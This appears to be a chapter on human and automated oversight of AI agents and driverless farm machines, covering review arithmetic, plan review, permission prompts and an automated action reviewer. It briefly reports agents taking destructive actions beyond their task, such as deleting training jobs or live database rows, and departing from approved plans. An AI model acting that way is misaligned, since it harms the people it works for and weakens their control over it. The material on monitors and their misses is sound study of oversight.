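The formula assumes that neither the human's nor the machine's estimates are consistently too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. If the human sees the machine's figure first, the errors are no longer independent, because the human's estimate then contains some of the machine's error. This is a reason for the human to make an estimate before seeing the machine's, even when the machine is more accurate. The human's estimate then gets less weight, but it still adds information.

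### When the human is the worse diagnostician

Many diagnoses are yes-or-no, such as whether a cow needs treatment, so the machine's answer and the reviewer's can't be averaged. A reviewer who can overrule the machine can replace a right answer with a wrong one, and this may happen often if the machine is better at diagnosis.

Whether review helps depends on how often the machine is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer notices and stops (the catch rate), and how often the reviewer overturns a correct diagnosis. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who has a 60% catch rate and overturns 4% of the 900 correct diagnoses would fix 60 errors and add 36, reducing the total from 100 to 76.

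If the machine improves and gets only 50 wrong, the same reviewer corrects 30 errors but adds 38, so the total rises from 50 to 58. This happens because the reviewer now has fewer errors to find and more correct answers to spoil. With these figures, review stops helping once the machine's error rate drops below about 6%.

The reviewer's skill can also decline. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding by Emberson and Das that US adults recognise AI-generated images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. If people like these overruled an accurate detector by eye, they would mostly add errors.

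These sums treat all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Examining a healthy cow wastes some labour, but missing a case of severe mastitis leaves the cow suffering and may kill her. It can therefore make sense to accept many needless examinations to catch one severe case. If the reviewer's mistakes would lead to needless surgery, far fewer of them would be acceptable.

Review is most likely to remove errors when the reviewer has information that the machine lacks, as when a shop owner knows that a popular product sold out. A reviewer who has the same evidence as the machine, less skill at reading it and little time is likely to add errors or approve everything.

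The designer can also have the system require a second measurement when the reviewer disagrees with the machine, instead of letting the reviewer overrule it. In the example with 50 errors, the reviewer disputes 68 diagnoses, of which 30 are wrong and 38 right. Suppose a further test settles each dispute, is right 90% of the time, and errs independently of both the machine and the reviewer. It corrects 27 of the 30 errors and spoils about 4 of the 38 correct diagnoses, so the total falls from 50 errors to about 27, whereas letting the reviewer overrule the machine raised it. This improvement requires 68 extra tests.

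On a dairy farm, a farmer who doubts an alert would test the cow's milk before dismissing the alert. In the web shop, the owner who suspects that the sold-out product matters would have the agent compare orders for that product with all other orders before anyone changes the payment code.

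## Checking the decision

Even a correct diagnosis usually leaves several reasonable options. Suppose the web-shop agent compares orders by product and finds that a popular item has sold out. That explains 40 of the 60 missing orders a day, and failed payments explain the other 20. The payment fault has an obvious repair. For the sold-out product, the owner could reorder from the usual supplier, pay more for a faster one, take orders in advance, or steer customers to a substitute. The agent can't tell from the logs which is best, because that depends on how much cash the owner has and how long customers will wait.

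### Four ways to check a decision

The owner's part in this choice can take four forms.

| What the person does | In the web shop | Place on the ten-level scale | What the person can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses among options | The agent lists remedies and the owner picks one | 2 for a full list, 3 for a short one, 4 if the agent recommends one | A remedy that isn't on the list |
| Approves one proposal | The agent asks to order 400 units from the usual supplier | 5 | Every alternative |
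| Edits a plan | The owner cuts the order to 200 and adds a notice to customers | Starts at 5 and moves lower as the owner rewrites more | Details too small for the plan |
| Sets goals and limits in advance | The owner allows up to $2,000 for stock and forbids price changes | 7 or 8 within the limits, 5 beyond them if the agent must ask | A poor choice within the limits |

Editing fits the scale worst because the person and the agent make the decision together, so it is hard to say who proposed it and who approved it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes software developers who revise plans with their agents and suggest solutions before any work starts.

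The operator of a camera sprayer sets limits by choosing a threshold. Of the four checks, only limits can govern hundreds of decisions an hour, but they won't stop an agent from spending $1,900 on something in the wrong colour.

Any check covers only what the person can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single action. If the owner approves "restock the product", that approval doesn't stop the agent from entering 4,000 units instead of 400.

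### Who decides what in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how people and an agent divide decisions, using about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions. It sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), then credited each one to the user or the agent.

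On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Both kinds belong to the decision-making phase of the farm scheme, since "execution" here means choosing how to do the work. Within that phase, people mostly choose the aim and the approach and leave the method to the agent, which also does nearly all the performing.

The agent took more actions per prompt when it made more of the decisions. It took about 8 when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions.

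These shares don't measure oversight directly. A user who asks for a feature has made a planning decision but hasn't checked one. The shares also give every decision equal weight, so choosing a file name may count as much as choosing to delete a customer database.

The study's results on expertise are more useful for deciding who should review. The model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user or the agent tended to correct the other. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if they tell the agent exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

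A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

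Occupation mattered much less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs. This is encouraging for the shop's owner, who can't read code but knows the stock, the suppliers and the customers.

However, Anthropic could not see what happened after a session ended, including whether anyone used the code. If the agent repaired the payment fault, the tests passed and the owner thanked it, the session would count as a verified success even if 40 orders a day were still missing. The model also judged expertise and success from the same transcript, so users may have looked more expert because their sessions went smoothly. The study leaves out sessions that ran without a person taking part, which presumably had the least human oversight.

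### A rejected plan is not a caught error

In August 2026, Anthropic reported rejection rates of 39% for plans and 3% for permission prompts. These rates don't measure how many of the plans or commands contained errors, so they don't show that plan review catches 13 times as many mistakes.

A rejection rate doesn't show what share of mistakes users catch. Suppose 20 out of 100 plans contain a serious mistake and users reject 39 plans. The catch rate could be 100%, if they reject all 20 bad plans, or zero, if they reject only sound ones. If they reject plans for reasons unrelated to the mistakes, they would stop about 8 of the 20 by luck, a catch rate of about 39%. The 3% rejection rate for commands doesn't show this either. If one command in 100 is dangerous, users who reject three could be catching it or missing it.

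People have good reasons to reject a plan that contains no error. Rejection may be the only way to ask for a change. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that lets the user either approve a plan or have it revised, so a user who wants to change only one step out of ten has to send the whole plan back.

People also find out what they want by looking at a proposal. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often didn't mention a brand until they saw the agent heading for one they didn't want. The agent had followed its instructions, but they were incomplete. Similarly, the shop's owner might ask the agent to recover the lost sales, see what restocking would cost, and decide to drop the product. Plan review is valuable here even though the agent made no mistake, because it lets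 the owner change the decision before spending anything.

Researchers can measure a catch rate only if they know where the errors are, which is why Anthropic planted dangerous commands in a separate test of permission prompts. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, they planted a defect in the agent's finished code that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

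Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. The rejection rate for plans is the same only by coincidence, since it is a share of all plans rather than of known errors. In 79% of the tasks where people missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

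Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results fit the session study's finding that knowledge of the task matters, and suggest that practice with agents doesn't replace it. The 39% figure may not apply to plans, because a reviewer can run finished code on a few examples but can only read a plan.

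### Whether people notice a bad plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review more directly. In the study, 248 people recruited online handled six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each step into an action. One group could only watch, one could edit the plan, one could correct the actions, and one could do both. Three of the six plans were flawed. The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

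The first two columns of figures below come from the group that only watched, and the last column comes from the group that could edit the plan but not the actions.

| Task | Agent's plan | People who trusted it | Correct results, watching only | Correct results, plan editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% |
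| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 3% |

On average, 86% of the people who only watched trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a sound one, so their trust was almost no help in telling the two apart. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them convincing even when they were wrong.

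The currency task is the best evidence for this. Its plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. Nearly nine in ten people trusted the plan anyway. The credit card plan is weaker evidence because it produced the right result 78% of the time despite its flaws, so trusting it was not foolish.

Letting people edit the plans significantly improved results in the currency task, but only from 0% to about 10%, and significantly worsened them in the alarm task. All three sound plans got worse on average after people had the chance to edit them, which is the same kind of damage a reviewer does by overruling correct diagnoses. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding.

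The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. A modern agent would be unlikely to lose a transaction because of how someone numbered the steps. Participants also had little at stake beyond a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. The share of bad plans has probably fallen since then, but that doesn't show people have become better at spotting the ones that remain.

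Later studies suggest that planning together helps mainly by preventing problems. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies that used plans, but those strategies didn't improve people's success at correcting such actions as much once they were visible.

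One possible explanation is that planning draws out what the user wants. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people do one spreadsheet task with a planning agent and a similar one with an agent that started work at once. The planning agent asked questions first, then showed a plan the user could edit. People answered 88 of its 99 questions, and those answers supplied 37% of the new requirements people expressed, while looking at the plan prompted only 7%.

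Only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly. Planning took slightly longer, 10.4 minutes against 8.8, but people then needed fewer rounds of corrections. The finished spreadsheets were much the same, but people preferred the planning version, and 14 said they liked being able to edit or rearrange the plan.

That last result should worry anyone who relies on plan review for safety, because people can feel in control without using the controls. The experiment didn't measure how many errors participants would catch, since the tasks, such as making a personal budget, had no single right answer and the researchers planted no errors. It does suggest that an agent's questions deserve as much attention as its plan. Kumar and colleagues warn that the questions bias people towards whatever the agent treats as important.

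Even people whose job is to find faults get tired. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes 13 people at an industrial research lab who had to repair plans that could contain errors. They checked intermediate results carefully at first, but later in their sessions they accepted plausible ones without checking.

### What a plan should contain

Approving an agent's work is demanding. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the approver has to judge each decision as an expert would, anticipate unintended outcomes, and remember what the agent has done and still plans to do. A well-written plan can reduce that work. For the web shop, the plan should include at least the following.

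- The diagnosis behind the plan, with its evidence: 40 missing orders a day are for the sold-out product and 20 are failed payments. The owner can then question the diagnosis before considering the remedy.
- The alternatives that the agent rejected, with reasons: another supplier delivers in two days instead of ten but charges 30% more. An owner who has the cash may prefer the faster one.
- The irreversible steps, listed separately: the agent can roll back the payment repair, but the supplier doesn't take returns.
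- The conditions for stopping to ask: the stock costs more than $2,000, or payments still fail after the repair.

One developer interviewed for *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) advised writing down what counts as finished before the agent starts. For the shop, that is 200 orders a day. If the agent's plan gives "payment tests pass" instead, the owner can see at once that the agent is working toward the wrong goal.

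The rejected alternatives are the easiest item to get wrong. An agent can list three poor options beside the one it recommends, and the owner will approve the recommendation with more confidence. Some of the developers had several agents work on a plan and used their disagreements to find gaps and weak assumptions. Such disagreements are a better source of alternatives, although agents built on the same model may well miss the same ones.

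Plan length is also a problem. Some participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment complained that the plans were far too detailed. Kumar and colleagues limited their plans to seven one-sentence steps with no technical details. People are more likely to read a short plan properly, but it may omit the quantity in a stock order. A sensible compromise is to keep reversible steps brief and give irreversible ones in full, including amounts and recipients.

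No experiment has yet shown that a plan with these items raises the catch rate. There is also little evidence on written plans in general. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examines plan files in open-source projects and calls their effect on outcomes the most pressing open question.

### What a plan cannot foresee

The main objection to plan review is that an agent often discovers the important facts only after it starts work. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that submits the receipts from a business trip. Partway through, the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly limit. The agent didn't know about the limit, so its plan couldn't have mentioned it. Agents that work through a screen have the same problem. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Plover* that unexpected dialogs and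 changing layouts can make an agent drift from what the user wanted.

For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have caught that by reading the plan. When people could correct the agent's actions as well as watch them, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%.

Agents can also depart from an adequate plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent on four AI models. The standard plan, which nothing forced the agent to follow, had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, repair it, and test the repair. One measure was the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at all, so a run that found the code, changed it and stopped would score 0.5. Their overall measure of compliance with the plan varied widely between models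 and fell by 13% on average on a second, harder set of problems.

Agents that followed the standard plan fixed more faults. Repeating the plan to them every five steps made them depart from it less and improved results, but a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. Developers had written these plans into the agent's general instructions, so agents may respond differently to a plan that a user has just approved. Still, an owner who approves a plan with a testing step should check afterwards that the agent ran the test.

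The objection is convincing about details, but to be worth reviewing, a plan only needs to settle what the owner would want to decide. Anthropic separates gaps that an agent can fill by itself, for example by looking something up, from questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer. The agent can work out a supplier's redesigned order form by itself, but if the supplier has raised its price by half, the owner should hear about it before the agent orders anything.

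The agent has to recognise which kind of gap it has met, and it may get this wrong. Anthropic trains its models on ambiguous situations and rewards them for pausing, but it says it is still working on the balance between asking too often and too rarely. Stopping conditions are therefore more dependable when ordinary software can enforce them. A payment card with a $2,000 limit will block a larger order even if the agent doesn't notice that anything has changed, whereas "ask if something important comes up" depends entirely on the agent's judgement.

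Some decisions need a second approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) combines a preview of the plan with a confirmation step before any action that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the normal scope. The owner would approve the plan to restock, then confirm the order itself once the final price and quantity were on the screen, where 4,000 units would be hard to miss.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Users Check?* that checking only the end result is risky because one early error can spoil everything that follows. But confirming every step is tedious. As a compromise, the spreadsheet agent had a button that ran the first few steps of the plan and then stopped so the user could check them. Six of the 24 participants used it.

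When work is easy to undo, it can be better to let the agent try something before anyone reviews a plan. Three of the 13 people who repaired faulty plans worked this way, running the plan early and using its failures to guide their edits. The web-shop agent could test the payment repair in an isolated copy of the site and put the result in its plan instead of a prediction. It can't test a non-returnable stock order this way, so the owner needs to review the order before the agent places it.

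## Watching the actions and stopping them

An agent can make a mistake in carrying out a sensible plan, so an owner who approved 400 units may end up with 4,000. A person can approve or refuse an action beforehand, watch the work and interrupt it, or inspect the results afterwards and undo whatever went wrong. Each of these checks works only under certain conditions.

| Check | Time | What the person must see | What ends the harm |
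|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The agent can wait for every answer | What the action will do, with its amounts and targets | A refusal |
| Watching and interrupting | Errors grow more slowly than the person reacts | The current state of the work | A stop that takes effect at once |
| Inspecting afterwards | The damage stays tolerable until someone looks | The results, or a record the agent can't alter | A way to undo the action |

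Suppose the web-shop agent is refunding customers whom the site charged twice, and it starts refunding the wrong people, one every ten seconds. A careful owner who approves each refund can stop the first wrong one. An owner who is watching and needs half a minute to notice and press stop halts the agent after about three wrong refunds. An owner who looks an hour later finds 360, and undoing them means asking those customers to return the money.

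Stopping can also do harm. A tractor that halts in a field usually just waits, but an agent that halts while moving customer records to a new database may leave them split between the old database and the new one. Whoever can stop the machine or agent needs to know beforehand what state the work will be left in.

### Supervising a driverless machine from a distance

A sprayer can't pause for approval of each spray, so its supervisor has to watch and interrupt. In *Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Mann, Edet and colleagues list seven things a remote supervisor should be able to do. Two are commands, one to start the machine and one to stop it or change its plans. The other five are checking the machine's readings, seeing its main parts live, finding it on a map, receiving warnings, and asking what it will do next.

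The supervisor could sit in the cab of another machine in the same field, at the edge of the field, in the farm office, or off the farm. A supervisor in another cab can reach a broken machine fastest but has to stop their own machine to deal with it. For large grain farms, the research that Mann and colleagues review favours the edge of the field, where the supervisor is close enough to make repairs and free to bring supplies.

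Their review also covers what the screen should show. In a survey of the farming community, at least 75% of respondents wanted to see, among other things, the wind and the sprayer's fuel level, boom height, spray pressure, application rate and nozzle condition. They also wanted warnings of blocked nozzles, obstacles and lost satellite signals. Nearly all of this concerns performing, so a supervisor could see whether the sprayer is applying the chosen dose, but not whether the dose suits the crop.

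Live video is popular, but researchers disagree about how much it helps. In an early simulator study, supervisors spent only 30% of their time watching the video. The video made them feel secure, but they rarely used it to detect faults.

Nunoo (2025), in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, tested whether video helps people supervise a farm machine remotely. Twenty people with no farming experience supervised a simulated sprayer for two trials of about ten minutes each, one with video of the spray booms and one without. Each trial had eight faults, such as a clogged nozzle or a low tank. When an indicator turned from green to red, the person clicked on it and picked the fault from a list. People correctly identified 150 of 160 faults with the video (94%) and 126 of 160 without it (79%). They took about three seconds to respond in both cases.

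These rates are probably higher than a farmer would achieve. The simulator produced nearly one fault a minute, while the supervisor of a real machine may wait hours for one. The sessions were short, and the recorded video had no network delay. Because every fault appeared on the indicators, the experiment shows only that video helps people interpret an alarm. It doesn't show whether video helps them notice a fault that the sensors have missed, which would be the best reason to have a second source of evidence.

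Supervisors will often be doing something else when an alarm comes. *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines* (Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann, 2025) compared a visual alert with a sound and a visual alert with a vibration, using 25 people who supervised a simulated sprayer. In quiet surroundings, people responded faster to the alert with vibration. With tractor noise in the background, the difference was not significant.

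In *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Ezeagba (2025) reports how quickly people responded to warnings while sitting in a tractor cab and searching the internet for answers to farming questions, as a farmer might while a machine works nearby. They looked at the warning in less than half a second on average, but took about 2.5 seconds to press the button that acknowledged it. In that time, a sprayer with a 36.6-metre boom moving at 20 km/h travels about 14 metres and covers roughly 500 square metres, and the supervisor still has to decide what to do.

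Deciding can take longer when a person's attention has drifted. In a study of driverless road vehicles, Newcastle University (2024) found that disengagement added 4.2 seconds to the time remote drivers needed to make critical decisions when they had to step in. A car at 50 km/h travels 58 metres in 4.2 seconds.

Telling people to pay attention is a poor solution, because a farmer would have to do so for a whole working day. In another sprayer experiment that Mann and colleagues describe, people responded faster when they watched the screen continuously than when they also played a game. But most of those who only watched grew bored, yawning, blinking and shifting in their seats.

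Manufacturers have mostly designed machines that don't need constant watching. New Holland's 2016 concept tractor, which Nunoo describes, let a supervisor follow it on a desktop computer or tablet. It could detect an obstacle, but the supervisor had to decide how to get around it. John Deere's driverless tractor likewise stops and waits for instructions. Quint Pottinger, the Kentucky farmer, planned to rely on alerts and a few checks a day.

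This arrangement relies on the machine to detect its own problems. If a planter's seed sensor fails, the tractor may drive perfectly all day while one row gets no seed, and it will send no alert. Pottinger's morning check of the planter could catch such a fault without the sensor.

The stop button depends on the network. Nunoo cites measurements by Green and colleagues showing that sharper video takes longer to arrive. If the video reaches the supervisor one second late and the stop command takes another second to reach the tractor, a tractor moving at 20 km/h travels 11 metres during those delays, plus the distance it covers while the supervisor reacts. A tractor that loses its connection can't receive the command, so it needs to stop by itself.

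### One dangerous command

An AI agent can usually wait for an answer, so developers of coding agents could rely on permission prompts. A prompt blocks an action until a person agrees to it, but it protects the owner only if that person reads it and recognises a bad action.

In 2026, Anthropic tested how often people reject a dangerous command when asked to approve it. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The researchers gave the same commands to Claude Code's automated reviewer.

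The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer stopped 937 (89%). The reviewer stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the automated reviewer. If every command had needed approval from both, the two together would have stopped 943, six more than the reviewer alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked and 5% of those it missed. Six cases are too few to be sure of the difference, but they give no sign that the testers were good at catching what the reviewer overlooked.

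People also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. People may stop reading after many prompts, but the drop could also reflect who reached the later ones. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates compare different people, and those who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth.

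The experiment has other limits. Anthropic makes the product, ran the study, and used the result to justify making automated review the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. A developer whose own customer database was at risk might read more carefully, and would know better which commands were normal there. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual.

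A catch rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The published results don't give the share of harmless commands that the testers or the reviewer stopped in this experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a separate test on 10,000 actions from the company's staff, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the 89% catch rate.

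The 13.6% figure should not be read as a fixed human ability either. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues refused 45% of unsafe requests, but they judged only a few requests, half of which were unsafe. The testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of routine ones, which is much closer to a developer's normal work.

Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own settings, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The data therefore support the direction of the experiment's result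 but can't confirm the size of the gap.

Even if people protecting their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of those commands. A permission prompt before every action is therefore a weak safeguard when there are many prompts and nearly all the actions are harmless.

### What experienced users do

Many users had stopped approving each action before the default changed. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts.

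Usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026 show how users' habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it.

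Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve actions beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. The Decoder, a news site, stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but more than nine turns in ten still run without interruption.

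The data don't show whether experienced users watch well. We don't know how many turns needed an interruption, so the 9% figure can't tell us what share of problems users caught. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help to continue alone (7%). An interruption is often evidence that the user was paying attention, but seldom that they prevented serious damage.

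Whether a person can watch an agent depends heavily on how long it works. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. People in a sprayer simulator soon started yawning, so few developers are likely to follow a 45-minute turn closely.

Human involvement was also lower where the work was harder. In a wider sample of agents that customers had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both are upper estimates, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. The gap exists partly because approving steps one by one becomes less practical as their number grows.

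Agents now hand parts of a task to other agents that work in parallel, which can also make the work harder to see. Anthropic acknowledges that a user can then no longer follow the job as a single thread of actions. An owner with one agent can read its latest step before deciding whether to stop it, but an owner with ten needs a summary, a list of the actions under way, and a way to stop all ten agents.

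Anthropic argues from its usage data that rules should not require a person to approve every action, and should focus instead on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The company benefits commercially from fewer interruptions, but its conclusion about approval prompts agrees with the planted-command experiment. The argument about monitoring is harder to support, because the rate of automatic approval could be high whether users watch closely or not at all. Only a test with known errors could distinguish the two.

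### When another AI approves the actions

In automated review, a machine rather than a person checks actions before they run, so it can stop actions that someone watching would notice too late. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran, whereas someone watching the screen might have had a few seconds to stop them.

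*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that sorts actions by whether they need review. The agent can read files freely because reading changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, because people can inspect and reverse the edits using version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the code. The reviewer checks the remaining actions, including most commands and any contact with outside services, unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule.

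The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. On its own, this stage would have stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in the company's test. If the first judgement is to block, the reviewer re-examines the action more carefully, which reduces that share to 0.4%.

The reviewer sees what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. A human approver rarely has this protection, because the agent usually writes the account the human reads.

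The reviewer also has to judge whether the user gave permission. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the deletion, because the user never named that job and it may belong to a colleague. When the agent delegates work to a second agent, the reviewer checks the instructions, because the second agent would otherwise treat them as the user's own wishes.

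A person who no longer approves actions can oversee the reviewer instead, starting by setting its rules. Claude Code users can specify which places the reviewer trusts, which actions it blocks, and which exceptions it allows. By default, it trusts only the project the agent is working in and has more than twenty blocking rules. The shop's owner might add the payment company's test system to the trusted places and block price changes. A careless exception, like a badly set threshold on a camera sprayer, can cause the same error thousands of times.

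Some rules can be absolute. Anthropic has a category of actions, such as sending out secret data, that the reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request. To go ahead, a person has to leave the automatic mode or run the command by hand, which makes it harder to approve the action out of habit.

The second part is to look at what the reviewer blocked. At Gusto, a company that uses automated review by default, about 10% of sessions included a block, so a person there would have far fewer actions to read than if they were asked to approve each one. Some blocks will show that a rule is too strict and hinders legitimate work. Others will show that the agent keeps trying to exceed its task, which the owner should know even though the reviewer prevented any harm.

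After a block, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue. The human is brought in after repeated blocks, and this request is much more informative than a routine prompt because something has already gone wrong several times. If nobody is available to ask, Anthropic has the software end the run.

Automated reviewers still let some dangerous actions through, often because they wrongly treat something the user said as permission. These misses are the hardest part to oversee because they produce no alert. To find them, a person has to inspect actions the reviewer allowed or trace damage back to the action that caused it.

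Random inspection finds rare errors slowly. If one allowed action in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including a dangerous one. Inspecting the kinds of action that could do the most harm, such as changes to payment settings, is more efficient. The owner can also have someone plant harmless test commands that look dangerous, as the researchers did with the human testers, and count how many the reviewer stops. This estimates the catch rate, at least for errors that resemble the planted ones.

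### The few actions that nobody can undo

Most of an agent's actions don't need a person's approval, because someone can reverse them later. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly one million sampled actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four irreversible ones.

If the owner has ten minutes to approve 500 prompts, each gets 1.2 seconds, which is hardly enough to read a command. With only four prompts, the owner has two and a half minutes for each, enough to check the quantity in a stock order against last month's sales. The owner can leave the other 496 actions to the automated reviewer and later inspection, provided that somebody does inspect them and that the method for undoing them works.

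Fewer prompts alone may not be enough. Even early in their sessions, the testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands. But they were already answering routine prompts then, so they had good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. If the agent asks only about actions that matter, people have a reason to look closely at each request. This would plausibly help, but the planted-command experiment did not test it.

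The owner can make careful review more likely by giving the approver something to do besides clicking. For a stock order, the system could ask the owner to enter the quantity before showing the agent's figure. If the owner types 400 and the agent has 4,000, the software can detect the mismatch. Having a pathologist record an estimate before seeing the AI's is the same precaution. It would be too tedious for 500 actions but takes little time for four.

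Someone also has to identify the irreversible actions, which is harder than listing dangerous commands because the same command can be harmless or destructive depending on the situation. For example, one common command returns a programmer's files to their last saved version, which does no harm if there are no unsaved changes but can otherwise destroy a day's work. Anthropic therefore gives its reviewer the current state of the files before the agent runs such a command. The reviewer also checks where the agent is sending code, because sending it to the team's private store is routine, but code sent to a public site can't be taken back once strangers have copied it.

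The 0.8% is also an average, and nearly half of the actions behind it came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. An agent that answers customers or pays suppliers would have a much higher share of irreversible actions, and requiring approval for all of them might again produce so many prompts that people stop reading them. The estimate could also miss harm that builds up over several steps, because an AI model made it by looking at individual actions.

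In that case, the designer can try to make some actions reversible. If the shop's system holds the agent's emails for ten minutes before sending them, the owner can cancel a bad one before it goes out. This moves the emails to level 6 on the ten-level scale, where the machine acts unless the human objects. The delay helps only if someone checks the emails during those ten minutes, so it suits an agent that works while staff are at their desks better than one that works overnight.

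Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when the automated reviewer is on. For the shop, that would include the final deployment of the payment repair.

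## Where the law requires a human to be

The law sometimes determines where a person must check a machine's work, leaving the designer no choice. Such laws differ in the phase they cover and in what they require of the person. Some require only presence, meaning that the person is in a certain place, even if asleep. Others require attention, meaning that the person watches what happens, or judgement, meaning that the person assesses the machine's work and decides whether to accept it.

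### An operator at the controls

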